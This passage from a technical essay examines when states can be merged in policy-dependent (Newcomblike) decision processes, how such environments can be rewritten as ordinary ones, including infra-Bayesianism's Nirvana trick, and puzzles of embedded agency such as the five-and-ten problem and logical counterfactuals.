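In u and v, the reward is certain once the player has chosen a button, while in w either button gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. In both processes, the player gets 1 with probability 1/2 whichever button they press, so every policy gives the same distribution over histories. But w is bisimilar to neither u nor v, because pressing A has a different value in each of the three states. The starting states s and s′ are therefore not bisimilar either.

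The distinction would matter to a player who could see the states, because they could earn 1 every time in the first process but only 1/2 on average in the second. It would also matter to a player who could press twice without leaving the state. In u and v, a button that has given a reward once will give it again, whereas in w it does so only half the time.

Castro and colleagues prove the same point using a process with only one action. A random transition determines whether the rewards will eventually be 1 forever or 2 forever. This transition happens at the first step from one starting state and at the second step from another. Both starting states give the same distribution over reward sequences, but the states reached after the first step are not bisimilar, because the outcome is already settled only in the first case.

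Bisimulation and the test on histories can coincide if we compare beliefs, which are probability distributions over the hidden states, instead of the states themselves. Castro and colleagues define a strong form of bisimulation for beliefs, which requires the updated beliefs to match again after every action and observation. They prove that two beliefs are bisimilar in this sense exactly when they give the same distribution over rewards and observations for every action sequence. *Trace Refinement in Labelled Markov Decision Processes* (2015) uses a similar equivalence for Markov chains, which have no choice of action.

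### A difference between states that only the policy creates

If we fix the policy that a policy-dependent environment reads, we get an ordinary induced environment, in which we can look for bisimilar states as before. It seems safe to merge two states if a single grouping that puts them together is a bisimulation in every induced environment.

A narrow search of preprints found no papers on bisimulation or state abstraction in performative or Newcomblike processes, though it may have missed some. Mandal takes the set of states as given. Chen and Huang mention a penalty based on features of states and actions, which may be the closest related idea, but it doesn't determine which states a planner can merge. The definitions are still enough to show that merging isn't always safe.

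Suppose a lamp shines red or green with equal probability in each round, and the player presses A or B. A judge who has read the player's policy gives a reward of 1 in every round if the policy acts differently on red and green, and 0 in every round if it doesn't.

For any fixed policy that the environment reads, the payment is the same for both colours and both buttons, and the next colour is random. Red and green are therefore bisimilar in every induced environment. Merging them leaves a single state, in which the player can't choose a button based on the colour. The best policy earns 1 per round in the original and 0 in the merged model. Randomising doesn't help, because a coin toss in the merged state gives each button the same probability on red as on green.

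The drop in the best value doesn't depend on the judge's all-or-nothing rule. Suppose the payment is instead the difference between the probabilities of pressing A on red and on green. The environment then responds continuously to the policy, but merging red and green still lowers the best value from 1 to 0.

The guarantee for ordinary processes fails here because it only covers comparisons between policies within one environment. If the judge has read the policy "A on red, B on green", a player who pressed A every time would still earn 1, so ignoring the colour would not reduce the reward. But adopting "always press A" as the policy also changes what the judge reads. This dependence on the policy also makes the good policy hard to learn. The two buttons are always equally good, so every policy is strongly ratifiable, and comparing action values gives a learner no basis for preferring the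 policies that earn 1.

### A condition that makes merging safe

Merging is safe if the environment can't detect how a policy varies within a group. To make this precise, let d(s) be the discounted share of time that policy π spends in state s, from a given start, when the environment has read π. The averaged policy π̄ acts the same way in every state of a group C, taking action a with probability

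π̄(a | C) = Σ d(s) π(a | s) / Σ d(s)

where both sums run over the states s in C. If π never visits C, any fixed rule for that group will do. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same division for single states, recovering a policy from how often each state and action occur together.

Merging states preserves the best value from the given start if the groups form a bisimulation in every induced environment and, for every policy π, the environment responds to π̄ exactly as it responds to π.

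For the proof, suppose the environment has read π, and let D(C) be the total share of time that π spends in group C. By the definition of π̄, the share of time that π spends in C taking action a is D(C) · π̄(a | C). The probability of moving into each group depends only on the current group and the action, so

D(C′) = (1 − γ) · P₀(C′) + γ · Σ D(C) · π̄(a | C) · P(C′ | C, a)

where P₀ gives the starting probabilities and the sum runs over all groups C and actions a. If π̄ acts in this same environment, its shares satisfy the same equation, which has only one solution because γ is below 1. The two policies therefore take each action in each group equally often. Rewards also depend only on group and action, so the policies earn the same.

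This means V(π, π) = V(π̄, π), where the first argument is the acting policy and the second is the policy the environment reads. The environment responds to π̄ as it does to π, so V(π̄, π) = V(π̄, π̄). So every policy has the same value as its averaged counterpart, which the merged model can express.

In the lamp game, the policy π, "A on red, B on green", averages to π̄, an even mix of A and B on both colours. V(π, π) and V(π̄, π) are both 1 per round, but V(π̄, π̄) is 0, so the equality that fails is V(π̄, π) = V(π̄, π̄), which depends on the environment's response.

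A version of Newcomb's problem with a lamp does meet the condition. Suppose the lamp is red a quarter of the time, and the predictor forecasts only how often the player one-boxes overall. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who one-boxes only on red finds the opaque box full a quarter of the time and averages 6.25. Averaging this policy over the two colours, weighted by how often each appears, gives a policy that one-boxes a quarter of the time on either colour and also averages 6.25. An unweighted average would one-box half of the time and earn 7.5, so it would not preserve the original policy's value.

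The same reasoning applies to careful cars. If other drivers know only how often these cars give way overall, a planner can ignore the day of the week, provided it makes no other difference to traffic. But if drivers learn that the cars give way only on Tuesdays, they may cut in more then. The days are then no longer bisimilar in the induced environment, so the ordinary test already rules out merging them.

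The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A judge who rewarded players for treating red and green alike would violate it, yet merging would not lower the best achievable reward, because the best policies ignore the colour. Such cases may be common on real roads, since Bell and colleagues suggest that other drivers may care whether a car's policy is simple enough to predict.

If averaging a policy leaves the transitions unchanged and shifts each expected reward by at most ε, merging lowers the best total reward by at most ε/(1 − γ). In the lamp game, the loss equals this bound if the judge gives a reward of ε instead of 1. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is 0.1.

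Even in ordinary processes, merging states that match only approximately requires care. Even-Dar and Mansour consider groups in which each state's rewards differ from the merged model's by at most ε, and its probabilities of moving to each group differ by at most ε in total. The best policy for the merged model then loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ) times the largest possible total reward, or a fifth of that total for the same γ and ε. If ε instead limits the difference in each probability separately, the loss can be arbitrarily large however small ε is, because many tiny differences can add up.

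### Bisimulation relative to one policy

Castro's 2019 work also loosens bisimulation by tying it to a single policy. Ordinary bisimulation compares states under every action, including terrible actions that no sensible agent would take. Castro considers this too pessimistic for an agent with a particular policy π, and compares only the averages that π produces:

- r^π(s) = Σ π(a | s) · r(s, a)
- P^π(C | s) = Σ π(a | s) · P(C | s, a)

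Two states are π-bisimilar if states can be grouped so that these two are together and all members of a group have the same r^π and the same probability under P^π of moving to each group. With the policy fixed, the process is a Markov chain, and π-bisimilar states have the same value under π. Castro also defines a distance between states that is zero for π-bisimilar states and never smaller than the difference between the two states' values under π. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes how neural networks use this distance to learn representations of states, so that states separated by a small distance have similar representations.

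The guarantee holds only for π. In the table above, u, v and w are all π-bisimilar for a player who tosses a coin, since each has value 1/2. A player who can see the states earns 1 by pressing A in u and B in v. Merging u with v would reduce the best value in those states to 1/2.

A similar dependence appears when a method weights states by how often one policy visits them. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an infinite chain of positions. A policy that always moves right gives no weight to the positions near the reward, so the agent sees only zero rewards and the model collapses. The model doesn't collapse under a policy that always moves left.

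For an ordinary process, we could remove the dependence on π by requiring one grouping to work for every policy. Merging would then be safe, because this requirement would be even stricter than bisimulation, since the policies include those that take the same action everywhere. The same requirement doesn't make merging safe in a policy-dependent environment. In the lamp game, red and green are π-bisimilar for every policy π, with the judge reading π each time, but merging them reduces the best value from 1 to 0.

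Fixing one agent in advance doesn't fully avoid the problem either. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) looks for a compressed description of the state that is sufficient for one fixed language-model agent, which doesn't learn a new policy afterwards. But compression can change how even a fixed agent behaves. A player who presses A on red and B on green can't keep doing this without being told the colour, and a judge who read the resulting policy would stop paying. The method tests a description by measuring how well the agent performs with it, which would reveal this loss as long as the judge in the test had read the new policy rather than the old one.

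## Rewriting a policy-dependent environment as an ordinary one

In ordinary environments, one exploring policy is enough to compare two environments, and merging bisimilar states loses no value. Both results can fail when the environment depends on the agent's policy. We could recover them by redescribing a policy-dependent environment as an ordinary one. One option is to treat the choice of a policy as a single action. Another is to let the predictor learn from the player's past actions. A more elaborate method, from infra-Bayesianism, replaces the environment with a set of ordinary environments, one for each prediction. Each method changes the problem, which affects what we can conclude.

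### Choosing a policy as a single action

Suppose the player in Newcomb's problem types a policy into a machine, which then plays the game by that policy. The predictor reads what the player typed. Typing the policy is now the player's only action, and the payoff depends only on which policy they type, so the environment is ordinary. The same rewriting works for any policy-dependent environment. The action is a policy π, and the observation is the whole history that follows, drawn from the distribution over histories that π produces in the original environment.

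The rewriting keeps the value of every policy. Typing "one-box" earns 10 and typing "two-box" earns 5, so a learner that tracks the average reward for each option will come to prefer one-boxing. The rewriting also makes the standard test of sameness usable again. Two rewritten environments pass the test exactly when every policy gives the same distribution over histories in both originals. This condition on the originals is called stochastic history equivalence. If the machine accepts only finitely many policies, a single lottery over them is enough to run the test, provided it gives every policy a chance of being chosen.

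The rewriting removes the comparison between actions. It keeps only the values V(p, q) with p = q, where p is the acting policy's probability of one-boxing and q is the read policy's. In the original environment, a committed one-boxer could get 15 by taking both boxes. That value is no longer part of the problem, because the machine always follows the policy it receives, so we can no longer ask whether one-boxing is ratifiable. A two-boxer can object that this is a different problem, since their argument concerns a player who is already facing the boxes.

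The machine must also accept stochastic policies if the environment responds to them. In Death in Damascus, for example, the traveller must be able to type "toss a coin at the last moment", because tossing the coin before typing would be too early to help.

The number of policies grows extremely fast with the number of rounds. With two actions and two possible observations per round, a deterministic policy for T rounds specifies an action for each of 2ᵀ − 1 situations. This gives 8 policies for two rounds, about two billion for five and about 10³⁰⁸ for ten. In an ordinary environment, a planner could solve the ten-round game by working backwards through its 349,525 partial histories. A learner that treats every policy as a separate option also wastes data, because it estimates the values of two policies separately even if they differ only after a rare observation. Chen and Huang's algorithm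 avoids this by assuming that similar policies have similar values.

### A predictor that learns from past actions

Now suppose that Newcomb's problem repeats, and that the predictor fills the opaque box with probability q. After each round, it moves q a fifth of the way towards 1 if the player one-boxed, or towards 0 otherwise. The environment is ordinary because the predictor's response depends only on past actions, although it depends on all of them. If the player can keep track of q, the environment is a Markov decision process with q as the state.

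Two-boxing still gains 5 in the current round. One-boxing instead makes q higher by 0.2 in the next round, by 0.16 in the one after, and so on, and the opaque box is worth 10q on average. With discount factor γ, the future gain from one-boxing once is

2γ + 1.6γ² + 1.28γ³ + … = 2γ / (1 − 0.8γ)

This is more than 5 when γ is above 5/6. A player with γ = 0.9 should therefore one-box in every round, and an ordinary learning program that tracks q can learn this. A program that optimizes for only the current round will two-box. The designers of the careful cars could likewise include the fleet's reputation in the state, as long as other drivers know about the cars only from encountering them on the road.

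However, a predictor that learns from actions is easier to exploit than one that reads the policy. Suppose Death goes to Damascus with probability q, and updates q in the same way after each night the traveller stays or flees. A traveller who alternates between the cities soon makes q alternate between about 0.44 and 0.56, and is always in the city that Death is less likely to visit. This traveller averages 5.56, while the best possible average against the original Death is 5. A Death who read the traveller's policy would know the pattern and be in the same city as the traveller every night.

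The rewriting doesn't work for a problem that occurs only once, because there are no past actions to learn from. It also fails for a predictor that reads the agent's source code before the agent has acted, and extending the history further back doesn't help because there are no earlier actions.

Some predictions concern situations that never arise, even if the environment repeats forever. In Transparent Newcomb, the predictor needs to know what the player would do on seeing the large box full. If it starts out expecting the player to take both boxes, it leaves the large box empty, so it never observes the player's choice when the box is full. A player who would have taken only the full box then gets at most 5 in every round. Repeated counterfactual mugging doesn't have this problem, because the coin lands tails in many rounds and Omega can record whether the player pays.

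### Judging a set of environments by its worst member

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that can't model their world exactly. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to hypotheses that each predict everything in the environment precisely, and the usual guarantees assume that one of these hypotheses is true. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, Kosoy argues that this assumption fails when an agent reasons about itself, because it can't model itself perfectly. The same problem arises with a predictor that can simulate the whole agent.

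In its simplest form, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of environments with no probabilities over them, which expresses Knightian uncertainty about which one is real. The agent values each policy by its expected reward in the environment in the set that is worst for that policy, then chooses the policy with the highest value. If the real environment is in the set, the agent's expected reward is at least that value.

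For example, Aryal and colleagues consider a slot machine with two arms. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change at every step for unknown reasons. The agent pulls the second arm because its worst case is 0.4, while the first arm's is 0.3. It keeps pulling the second arm even if the first has paid more for a long time, since the hypothesis allows the first arm to get worse as soon as the agent switches to it. A Bayesian agent would need a prior over the probabilities, and some priors favour the first arm.

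### Nirvana

To describe Newcomb's problem this way, we build an ordinary environment for each possible prediction, one where the opaque box is always full and one where it is always empty. If we leave the payoffs as they are, one-boxing yields 10 or 0 and two-boxing yields 15 or 5. Two-boxing has the better worst case, 5 rather than 0, so the agent two-boxes.

Kosoy and Appel's construction adds a rule that an agent who acts against the fixed prediction immediately receives an infinite reward, called Nirvana.

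| | Prediction fixed at one-boxing | Prediction fixed at two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | ∞ | **10** |
| Two-box | ∞ | 5 | **5** |

The agent now one-boxes. No one expects it to reach Nirvana, whose only purpose is to stop a wrong prediction from being the worst case. We can picture an adversary who sees the agent's policy and then picks the environment that makes the reward as low as possible. This adversary has to predict correctly, because a mistake would give the agent an infinite reward.

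For other problems, we likewise take the environment that each deterministic policy induces and add Nirvana for any action that contradicts the policy. In counterfactual mugging, a player who pays on tails averages $4,950 if Omega has predicted payment. If Omega has predicted refusal, paying on tails contradicts the prediction and leads to Nirvana, so the expected reward is infinite. The worst case is therefore $4,950 for paying and, by the same reasoning, $0 for refusing, so the agent pays. Counterfactual mugging isn't an ordinary environment even for deterministic policies, but the construction can represent it because it uses a set of ordinary environments.

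*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* also works through XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of having termites, which would cause $1 million of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites and can predict what the owner will do sends a letter only if there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or if there are termites and the owner won't pay. An owner who would pay gets the letter whenever there are no termites and loses $10,990 on average. An owner who would refuse gets it only when there are termites and loses $10,000 on average. Once the letter arrives, paying is evidence that the house has no termites, but it doesn't remove any, and the infra-Bayesian agent refuses to pay.

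The predictions in the set must be deterministic policies. Suppose we also included the prediction that the player one-boxes once in a million rounds. A player who always one-boxes never contradicts this prediction, because it allows one-boxing, but under it the box is almost certainly empty. The worst case for one-boxing would drop to nearly 0, and the agent would two-box again. Problems that reward randomness therefore need a coin in the environment, with "follow the coin" as an extra action. In Damascus, Death can predict that the traveller will follow the coin without knowing how it will land.

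### Predictions that the agent cannot contradict

The construction fails for transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. The payoffs are the same as before. In the table below, the action for a full large box comes first in each policy's name, so "one/both" means taking only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty.

| Policy | Predicted one/one | Predicted one/both | Predicted both/one | Predicted both/both | Worst case |
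|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One/one | 10 | 10 | 0 | ∞ | 0 |
| One/both | 10 | 10 | ∞ | 5 | **5** |
| Both/one | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | ∞ | 0 |
| Both/both | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 5 | **5** |

One/both and both/both tie at 5, although against the actual predictor one/both gets 10 and both/both gets only 5. The tie comes from the environment whose fixed prediction is "both/both". The large box is empty there, so a one/both player takes both boxes, as predicted, and gets 5. The prediction is wrong about what the player would do on seeing a full box, but the player never sees one and so can't contradict it.

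A small chance of error changes this. Suppose that 1% of the time the predictor fills the large box when it should leave it empty, or leaves it empty when it should fill it. Under every policy, the agent now has some chance of seeing a full box and some chance of seeing an empty one. Any wrong prediction therefore gives the agent some chance of Nirvana, and because the reward there is infinite, any chance of it makes the expected reward infinite. The worst case for each policy is then the one in which the predictor predicts that policy correctly. These worst-case values are 9.90 for one/one, 9.95 for one/both, 0.15 for both/one and 5.10 for both/both, so the agent chooses one/both, which is the best policy.

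If Nirvana has a finite value N, the size of N matters. A player following one/both against the fixed prediction "both/both" expects 0.99 · 5 + 0.01 · N, which exceeds the 5.10 from both/both only if N is above 15. The correct prediction becomes the worst case only if N is at least 500, and this threshold rises as errors become rarer.

Perfect Transparent Newcomb violates a condition called pseudocausality. A problem satisfies this condition if it has an optimal policy π\* such that every policy whose possible histories all fit π\* is also optimal. In Transparent Newcomb, both/both leads only to the history "see an empty box, take both, get 5". This history fits the optimal policy one/both, but both/both isn't optimal. The other optimal policy, one/one, fails in the same way, because the only history both/one leads to fits one/one, but both/one isn't optimal. In counterfactual mugging, refusing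 leads half of the time to a history that doesn't fit the policy of paying, so pseudocausality holds.

Perfect predictors are therefore harmless in many problems. They cause trouble when the best policy gives something up in a good situation to make that situation possible, as when the player sees that the large box is full and leaves the small one behind. A wrong prediction then keeps the player out of the situation in which they could prove it wrong. XOR blackmail doesn't have this problem, because the owner refuses to pay in a bad situation to make it rarer. A wrong prediction would bring more letters, and the owner would prove it wrong by refusing.

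### The objection that Nirvana adds nothing

*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* presents the infra-Bayesian approach as making optimal decisions in problems where the two main decision theories fail. Causal decision theory, which considers only an action's effects, two-boxes in Newcomb's problem. Evidential decision theory, which also treats an action as evidence, pays the blackmailer. Critics reply that the Nirvana trick only produces the answer its users have already assumed. They argue that users could delete the cases in which the predictor is wrong instead of giving them an infinite reward and then ignoring them. Without those cases, one-boxing brings 10 and two-boxing brings 5, so no decision theory is needed to choose between them. The failure in Transparent Newcomb supports this objection, because the trick rules out wrong predictions only where someone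 has arranged for the agent's actions to expose them.

The theory's developers have replied that Nirvana follows from a natural way of updating on one's own policy. Suppose a hypothesis about the whole world, including the agent, allows two histories. In one, the agent one-boxes and finds 10, and in the other it two-boxes and finds 5. We divide the rewards by 10, so that the best is 1. To evaluate one-boxing, the agent updates on the event that it one-boxes, which rules out the second history. As Aryal and colleagues explain, an infra-Bayesian update keeps a fixed credit for a ruled-out history instead of deleting it, so that later choices agree with the original plan. If the credit is 1, the two histories are worth 1 and 1 under one-boxing, and 1 and 0.5 under two-boxing. The worst cases are then 1 and 0.5, so the agent one-boxes. If the credit were 0, both actions would have a worst case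 of 0 and the agent would have no reason to prefer either. Crediting ruled-out histories with the best possible reward therefore has the same effect as Nirvana.

This makes the trick less arbitrary but doesn't fully answer the objection. The two starting histories already exclude a wrong prediction, so the assumption that the predictor is accurate has only moved to an earlier step.

Kosoy has also pointed out that the theory can do without Nirvana. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* sets out a version in which the probabilities of all outcomes may add up to less than 1, and the missing part is the probability of a logical contradiction. When an action contradicts the fixed prediction, the probability of that history becomes 0. The agent minimises its worst expected loss on a scale from 0 to 1, and a history with probability 0 contributes no loss. This is close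 to the crossing out that critics recommend. On this scale a contradiction is only as good as the best real outcome, so it works like a finite Nirvana.

The finite scale matters in the essay's noisy version of Transparent Newcomb, where the predictor still fills the large box with a small probability ε when it expects the player to take both boxes on seeing it full. In a single round, one/both and both/both have the same worst-case loss, so the small chance of a contradiction isn't enough to separate them. If the problem repeats and the adversary keeps predicting both/both against a player who follows one/both, the probability of getting through n rounds without a contradiction is (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.01, this is 37% after 100 rounds and 0.7% after 500. Eventually the adversary does better by predicting correctly in most rounds, and one/both becomes the best policy.

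The strongest reply concerns learning. The essay includes a theorem that, under pseudocausality, the optimal loss in the infra-Bayesian version of a repeated problem approaches the optimal loss in the original. An agent with this version among its hypotheses must therefore learn to one-box to achieve low regret, where regret is how far it falls short of the best policy. A learner that compares action values, as in the work of Bell and colleagues, goes wrong because it can't represent the link between its policy and the prediction. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can, which is a real contribution even if one-boxing then follows easily. But the theorem only describes what a successful learner would have to do, without providing an efficient way to learn it.

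Failing in perfect Transparent Newcomb may also be acceptable from the standpoint of learning. An agent that sees something its hypothesis rules out should normally give up the hypothesis, so it is hard to require that the agent also follow the hypothesis's optimal policy in that situation. On this view, a fair problem must be pseudocausal. This requirement is stricter than the usual one, that agents with the same policy get the same result. Perfect Transparent Newcomb meets the usual requirement, and an agent using functional decision theory makes the optimal choice in it. Such an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy and accurate prediction of its reasoning. The essay describes the infra-Bayesian approach as an approximation to functional decision theory that has the advantage that a learning agent can run it as code.

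### What the 2026 implementation tests

Aryal and colleagues have written such code for problems with a single state. In their version of Newcomb's problem, one-boxing pays 10 if the predictor expected it and 0 otherwise, and two-boxing pays 1 more in each case. The predictor has an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. If the agent's policy one-boxes with probability p, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). A perfect predictor therefore expects it with probability p, and one with an accuracy of 0.5 guesses at random. The average payoff is

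V(p) = 10[p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

The coefficient of p is zero when α = 11/20 = 0.55. The best policy is to one-box every time above that accuracy and two-box every time below it. At 0.55, every policy averages 5.5. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the optimal policy and earned the optimal reward across the range of accuracies. Aryal and colleagues report that the approach also finds the best policies in Death in Damascus and the coordination game.

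These results show that the program evaluates policies correctly, but not that an agent can learn to one-box. The agent receives the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy at the start, and Aryal and colleagues state that there is nothing to learn in this setting. The agent calculates what each policy on a list would earn from a predictor that has read it, then picks the best, which amounts to choosing a policy as a single action. When the environment is fully known, the set of environments has only one member, so the worst case is the ordinary expected value and infra-Bayesian pessimism has no effect. A few lines of code that maximised V(p) would give the same results.

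The paper tests learning, but on slot machines that don't respond to the policy. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better arm also occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky. When 99% of worlds were risky but a Bayesian agent thought only 1% were, the Bayesian agent's median regret was about 610 if it always took the arm it rated higher, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. With a correct prior, the Bayesian agent did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent knew it, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a median regret of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for the Bayesian agent.

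A harder test would hide the predictor's accuracy α and make the agent infer it from its payoffs. The agent would then have to choose its exploring policy carefully. If it one-boxes with probability p = 1/2, the predictor predicts one-boxing with probability 1/2 whatever α is, so the agent gets the same distribution of payoffs from a perfect predictor as from a random one. An agent that always one-boxes finds the 10 with probability α and can estimate α directly, but only if it already knows the formula that connects the predictor's accuracy to its response.

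## Does "all policies" make sense for an agent that is part of its world?

Every comparison of environments so far has assumed that someone can replace an agent's policy with another and see what happens. That is easy to imagine for a player at a two-button machine, but harder for what Demski and Garrabrant call an embedded agent, which is part of the world it acts on. A program running on a computer in a room is one of the physical processes in that room, so changing its policy means changing the world.

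Comparing environments under all policies rests on five premises:

1. The agent's policy can vary while the rest of the world stays the same.
2. There is a fact about what would happen under a policy the agent does not have.
3. The agent could have any of the policies.
4. The world responds to the agent's policy and to nothing else about the agent.
5. The policy lasts until the end of the history, and the boundary between agent and environment does not move.

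### Varying the policy while the world stays fixed

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If we vary one program's choice and hold the other's probability of cooperating at p, the expected payoff is 2p for cooperating and 2p + 1 for defecting, so defecting looks better by 1 whatever p is. But identical programs will do the same thing, so the only possible payoffs are 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

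Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, study such problems by adding a hidden state, a fact that the agent can't see and that may be linked to both its actions and its observations. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is whether the opaque box is full. There are then three ways to vary what the agent does:

- Intervening on an action sets the action and leaves the probabilities of the hidden state alone. Observation o then has probability Σ P(s) · P(o | s, a), where the sum runs over the hidden states s.
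- Conditioning on an action treats it as evidence about the hidden state, so P(s | a) replaces P(s).
- Conditioning on a policy treats all the agent's remaining actions as evidence, including those it has yet to take.

These differ in a version of Newcomb's problem where the player may look into the opaque box before choosing. The box is full half the time, the predictor is 99% accurate, and the sums are the original $1,000 and $1,000,000.

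| Policy | Intervening on actions | Conditioning on actions | Conditioning on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box without looking | 500,000 | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| Two-box without looking | 501,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| Look, then one-box | 500,000 | 500,000 | 990,000 |
| Look, then two-box | 501,000 | 501,000 | 11,000 |

Choosing to look is not evidence about what the box contains, so a player who conditions on one action at a time expects a 50% chance of finding it full. Conditioning on the whole policy "look, then one-box" raises that to 99%, because most players who are going to one-box have a full box in front of them. The table has no column for intervening on a whole policy because Everitt and colleagues prove that this gives the next observation the same probability as intervening on the next action alone. An action that is set from outside is not evidence of anything.

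The standard test for ordinary environments is an intervention, because it replaces the policy's factor and keeps the environment's. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) shows that reasoning this way can lead to bad decisions when the world contains a predictor. In its version of Death in Damascus, Death foresees everything except the toss of one truly random coin, which the traveller can buy for $1. The traveller values survival at $1,000,000, and using the coin gives a 50% chance of it. A traveller who reasons by intervention turns the coin down, because they imagine changing their own destination while Death's stays the same. Whatever probability they give to Death being in Damascus, one of the two cities then seems to offer at least a 50% chance of survival without the coin.

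Conditioning can also lead to the wrong choice. In the toxoplasmosis problem of Everitt and colleagues, half of all agents carry a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. When they meet a kitten, 80% of infected agents pet it, but only 20% of healthy ones do. Petting has a utility of 1 and the illness has a utility of −10. Conditioning on the action gives an expected utility of −7 for petting and −2 for not petting, so the agent leaves the kitten alone. Intervening on the action gives −4 for petting and −5 for not petting, so the agent pets the kitten. This is the better choice because petting a kitten doesn't infect anyone.

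According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the difference is that a predictor works out what the agent's decision procedure will do, and a parasite does not. They compare the agent and predictor to two calculators that give the same answer to the same sum, although neither influences the other. If the agent's decision procedure had a different output, an accurate prediction would differ too, but the infection would not.

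The premise is therefore false for worlds with copies or predictors, but a weaker version is enough for comparing environments. We can let everything that depends on the policy change with it, while keeping fixed the rule that maps each policy to a response. A Newcomblike decision process has this form.

Someone still has to decide what depends on the policy, and observed histories may not determine the answer. Suppose we replace the hidden state in Newcomb's problem with chance, so that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 with probability 99%. The probability of each action, and of each payoff given that action, stays the same. But the expected payoff of intervening to one-box rises from $500,000 to $990,000. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

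An agent's list of possible environments may also leave out worlds that contain copies of the agent. AIXI considers every environment that a program can at least approximate, but AIXI itself is harder to compute than any of these. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a world containing a second AIXI is therefore not on the first one's list, so guarantees that assume the true environment is on the list no longer apply. Wyeth and Hutter describe a fix in which the agent and its environments can all consult a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that puts them on the same level of computability. The agent can then consider worlds that contain its equals, but it still needs unlimited computing power.

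### Policies the agent does not have

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants as much money as possible can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. Demski and Garrabrant use this problem to show what can go wrong when an agent reasons about its own program.

The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes the 5, it gets x, and if it takes the 10, it gets y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. If it finds none in the time allowed, it takes the 10. The world is a second program, which pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent can refer to the code of both programs in its proofs.

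We would expect the agent to find no such proof and take the 10. But let S be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose S has a proof. A long enough search finds it, and the agent takes the 5 because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of S is true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and the agent doesn't take the 10.
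3. So if S has a proof, S is true. The agent's proof system can go through steps 1 and 2 itself, so it proves this.
4. Löb's theorem states that a system that proves "if S has a proof, then S is true" also proves S.
5. S therefore has a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the 5.

Thinking longer won't help the agent, because S is true. Demski and Garrabrant admit that their example favours the 5, since the 10 is only the default. An agent that looks for any proof about both bills, starting with the shortest, would take the 10 in this simple world. But if we replace the world's program with a more complicated one that always gives the same results, the shortest proof may again be spurious, like the proof of S.

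This kind of "if" would also make the all-policies test nearly empty. For a deterministic program in a deterministic world, "if the program had policy π, both worlds would produce the same history" is true for every π other than the program's actual policy. Two worlds would therefore pass the test whenever they produced the same history under that actual policy.

Using probabilities doesn't solve the problem. An agent that is certain to take the 5 gives taking the 10 a probability of zero, so the probability of any result given that it takes the 10 is 0/0. Everitt and colleagues avoid this by requiring their model to give every action a positive probability. They acknowledge that this makes the model differ from reality, since the policies they study are deterministic.

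A small chance of acting differently makes the division possible, but the result may be useless. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. If it takes that action, it has been damaged and would pay a significant sum for a reset, so it may rate the best action below a worse one.

Forcing the agent to try every action now and then gives it real data, provided it can't predict when it will explore. Demski and Garrabrant object with the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or would see no point in punishing an anomaly. But a settled policy of stealing would cost the applicant the job. Exploration changes what the agent does but barely changes the policy that the interviewer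 reads.

We need an account of logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would follow if a fixed program returned something it doesn't return. There are several proposals.

One response is to replace the logician's "if" with the "if" of ordinary speech. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* considers a sender who is programmed to skip a message when she knows that the receiver will get it anyway. Suppose her program checks whether "if she skips, the receiver gets the message" is true in the logician's sense. If she sends, the statement is true just because she doesn't skip, so she should have skipped. If she skips, it is false because the receiver doesn't get the message, so she should have sent. The paper uses counterfactual conditionals instead, such as "if the match were dry, it would light". But we usually evaluate these by considering another possible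 world. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that there is no possible world where a given function returns a different output for the same input, just as there is none where 6288 + 1048 equals something other than 7336.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) reports another remedy, in which the agent acts against any proof about its own action. For example, if it finds a proof that it won't take the 10, it takes the 10. Step 2 then fails, because the agent's proof system can't rule out that the agent will find such a proof and act against it. Like unpredictable exploration, this keeps the agent from knowing its choice in advance, but it helps only agents that reason by proof.

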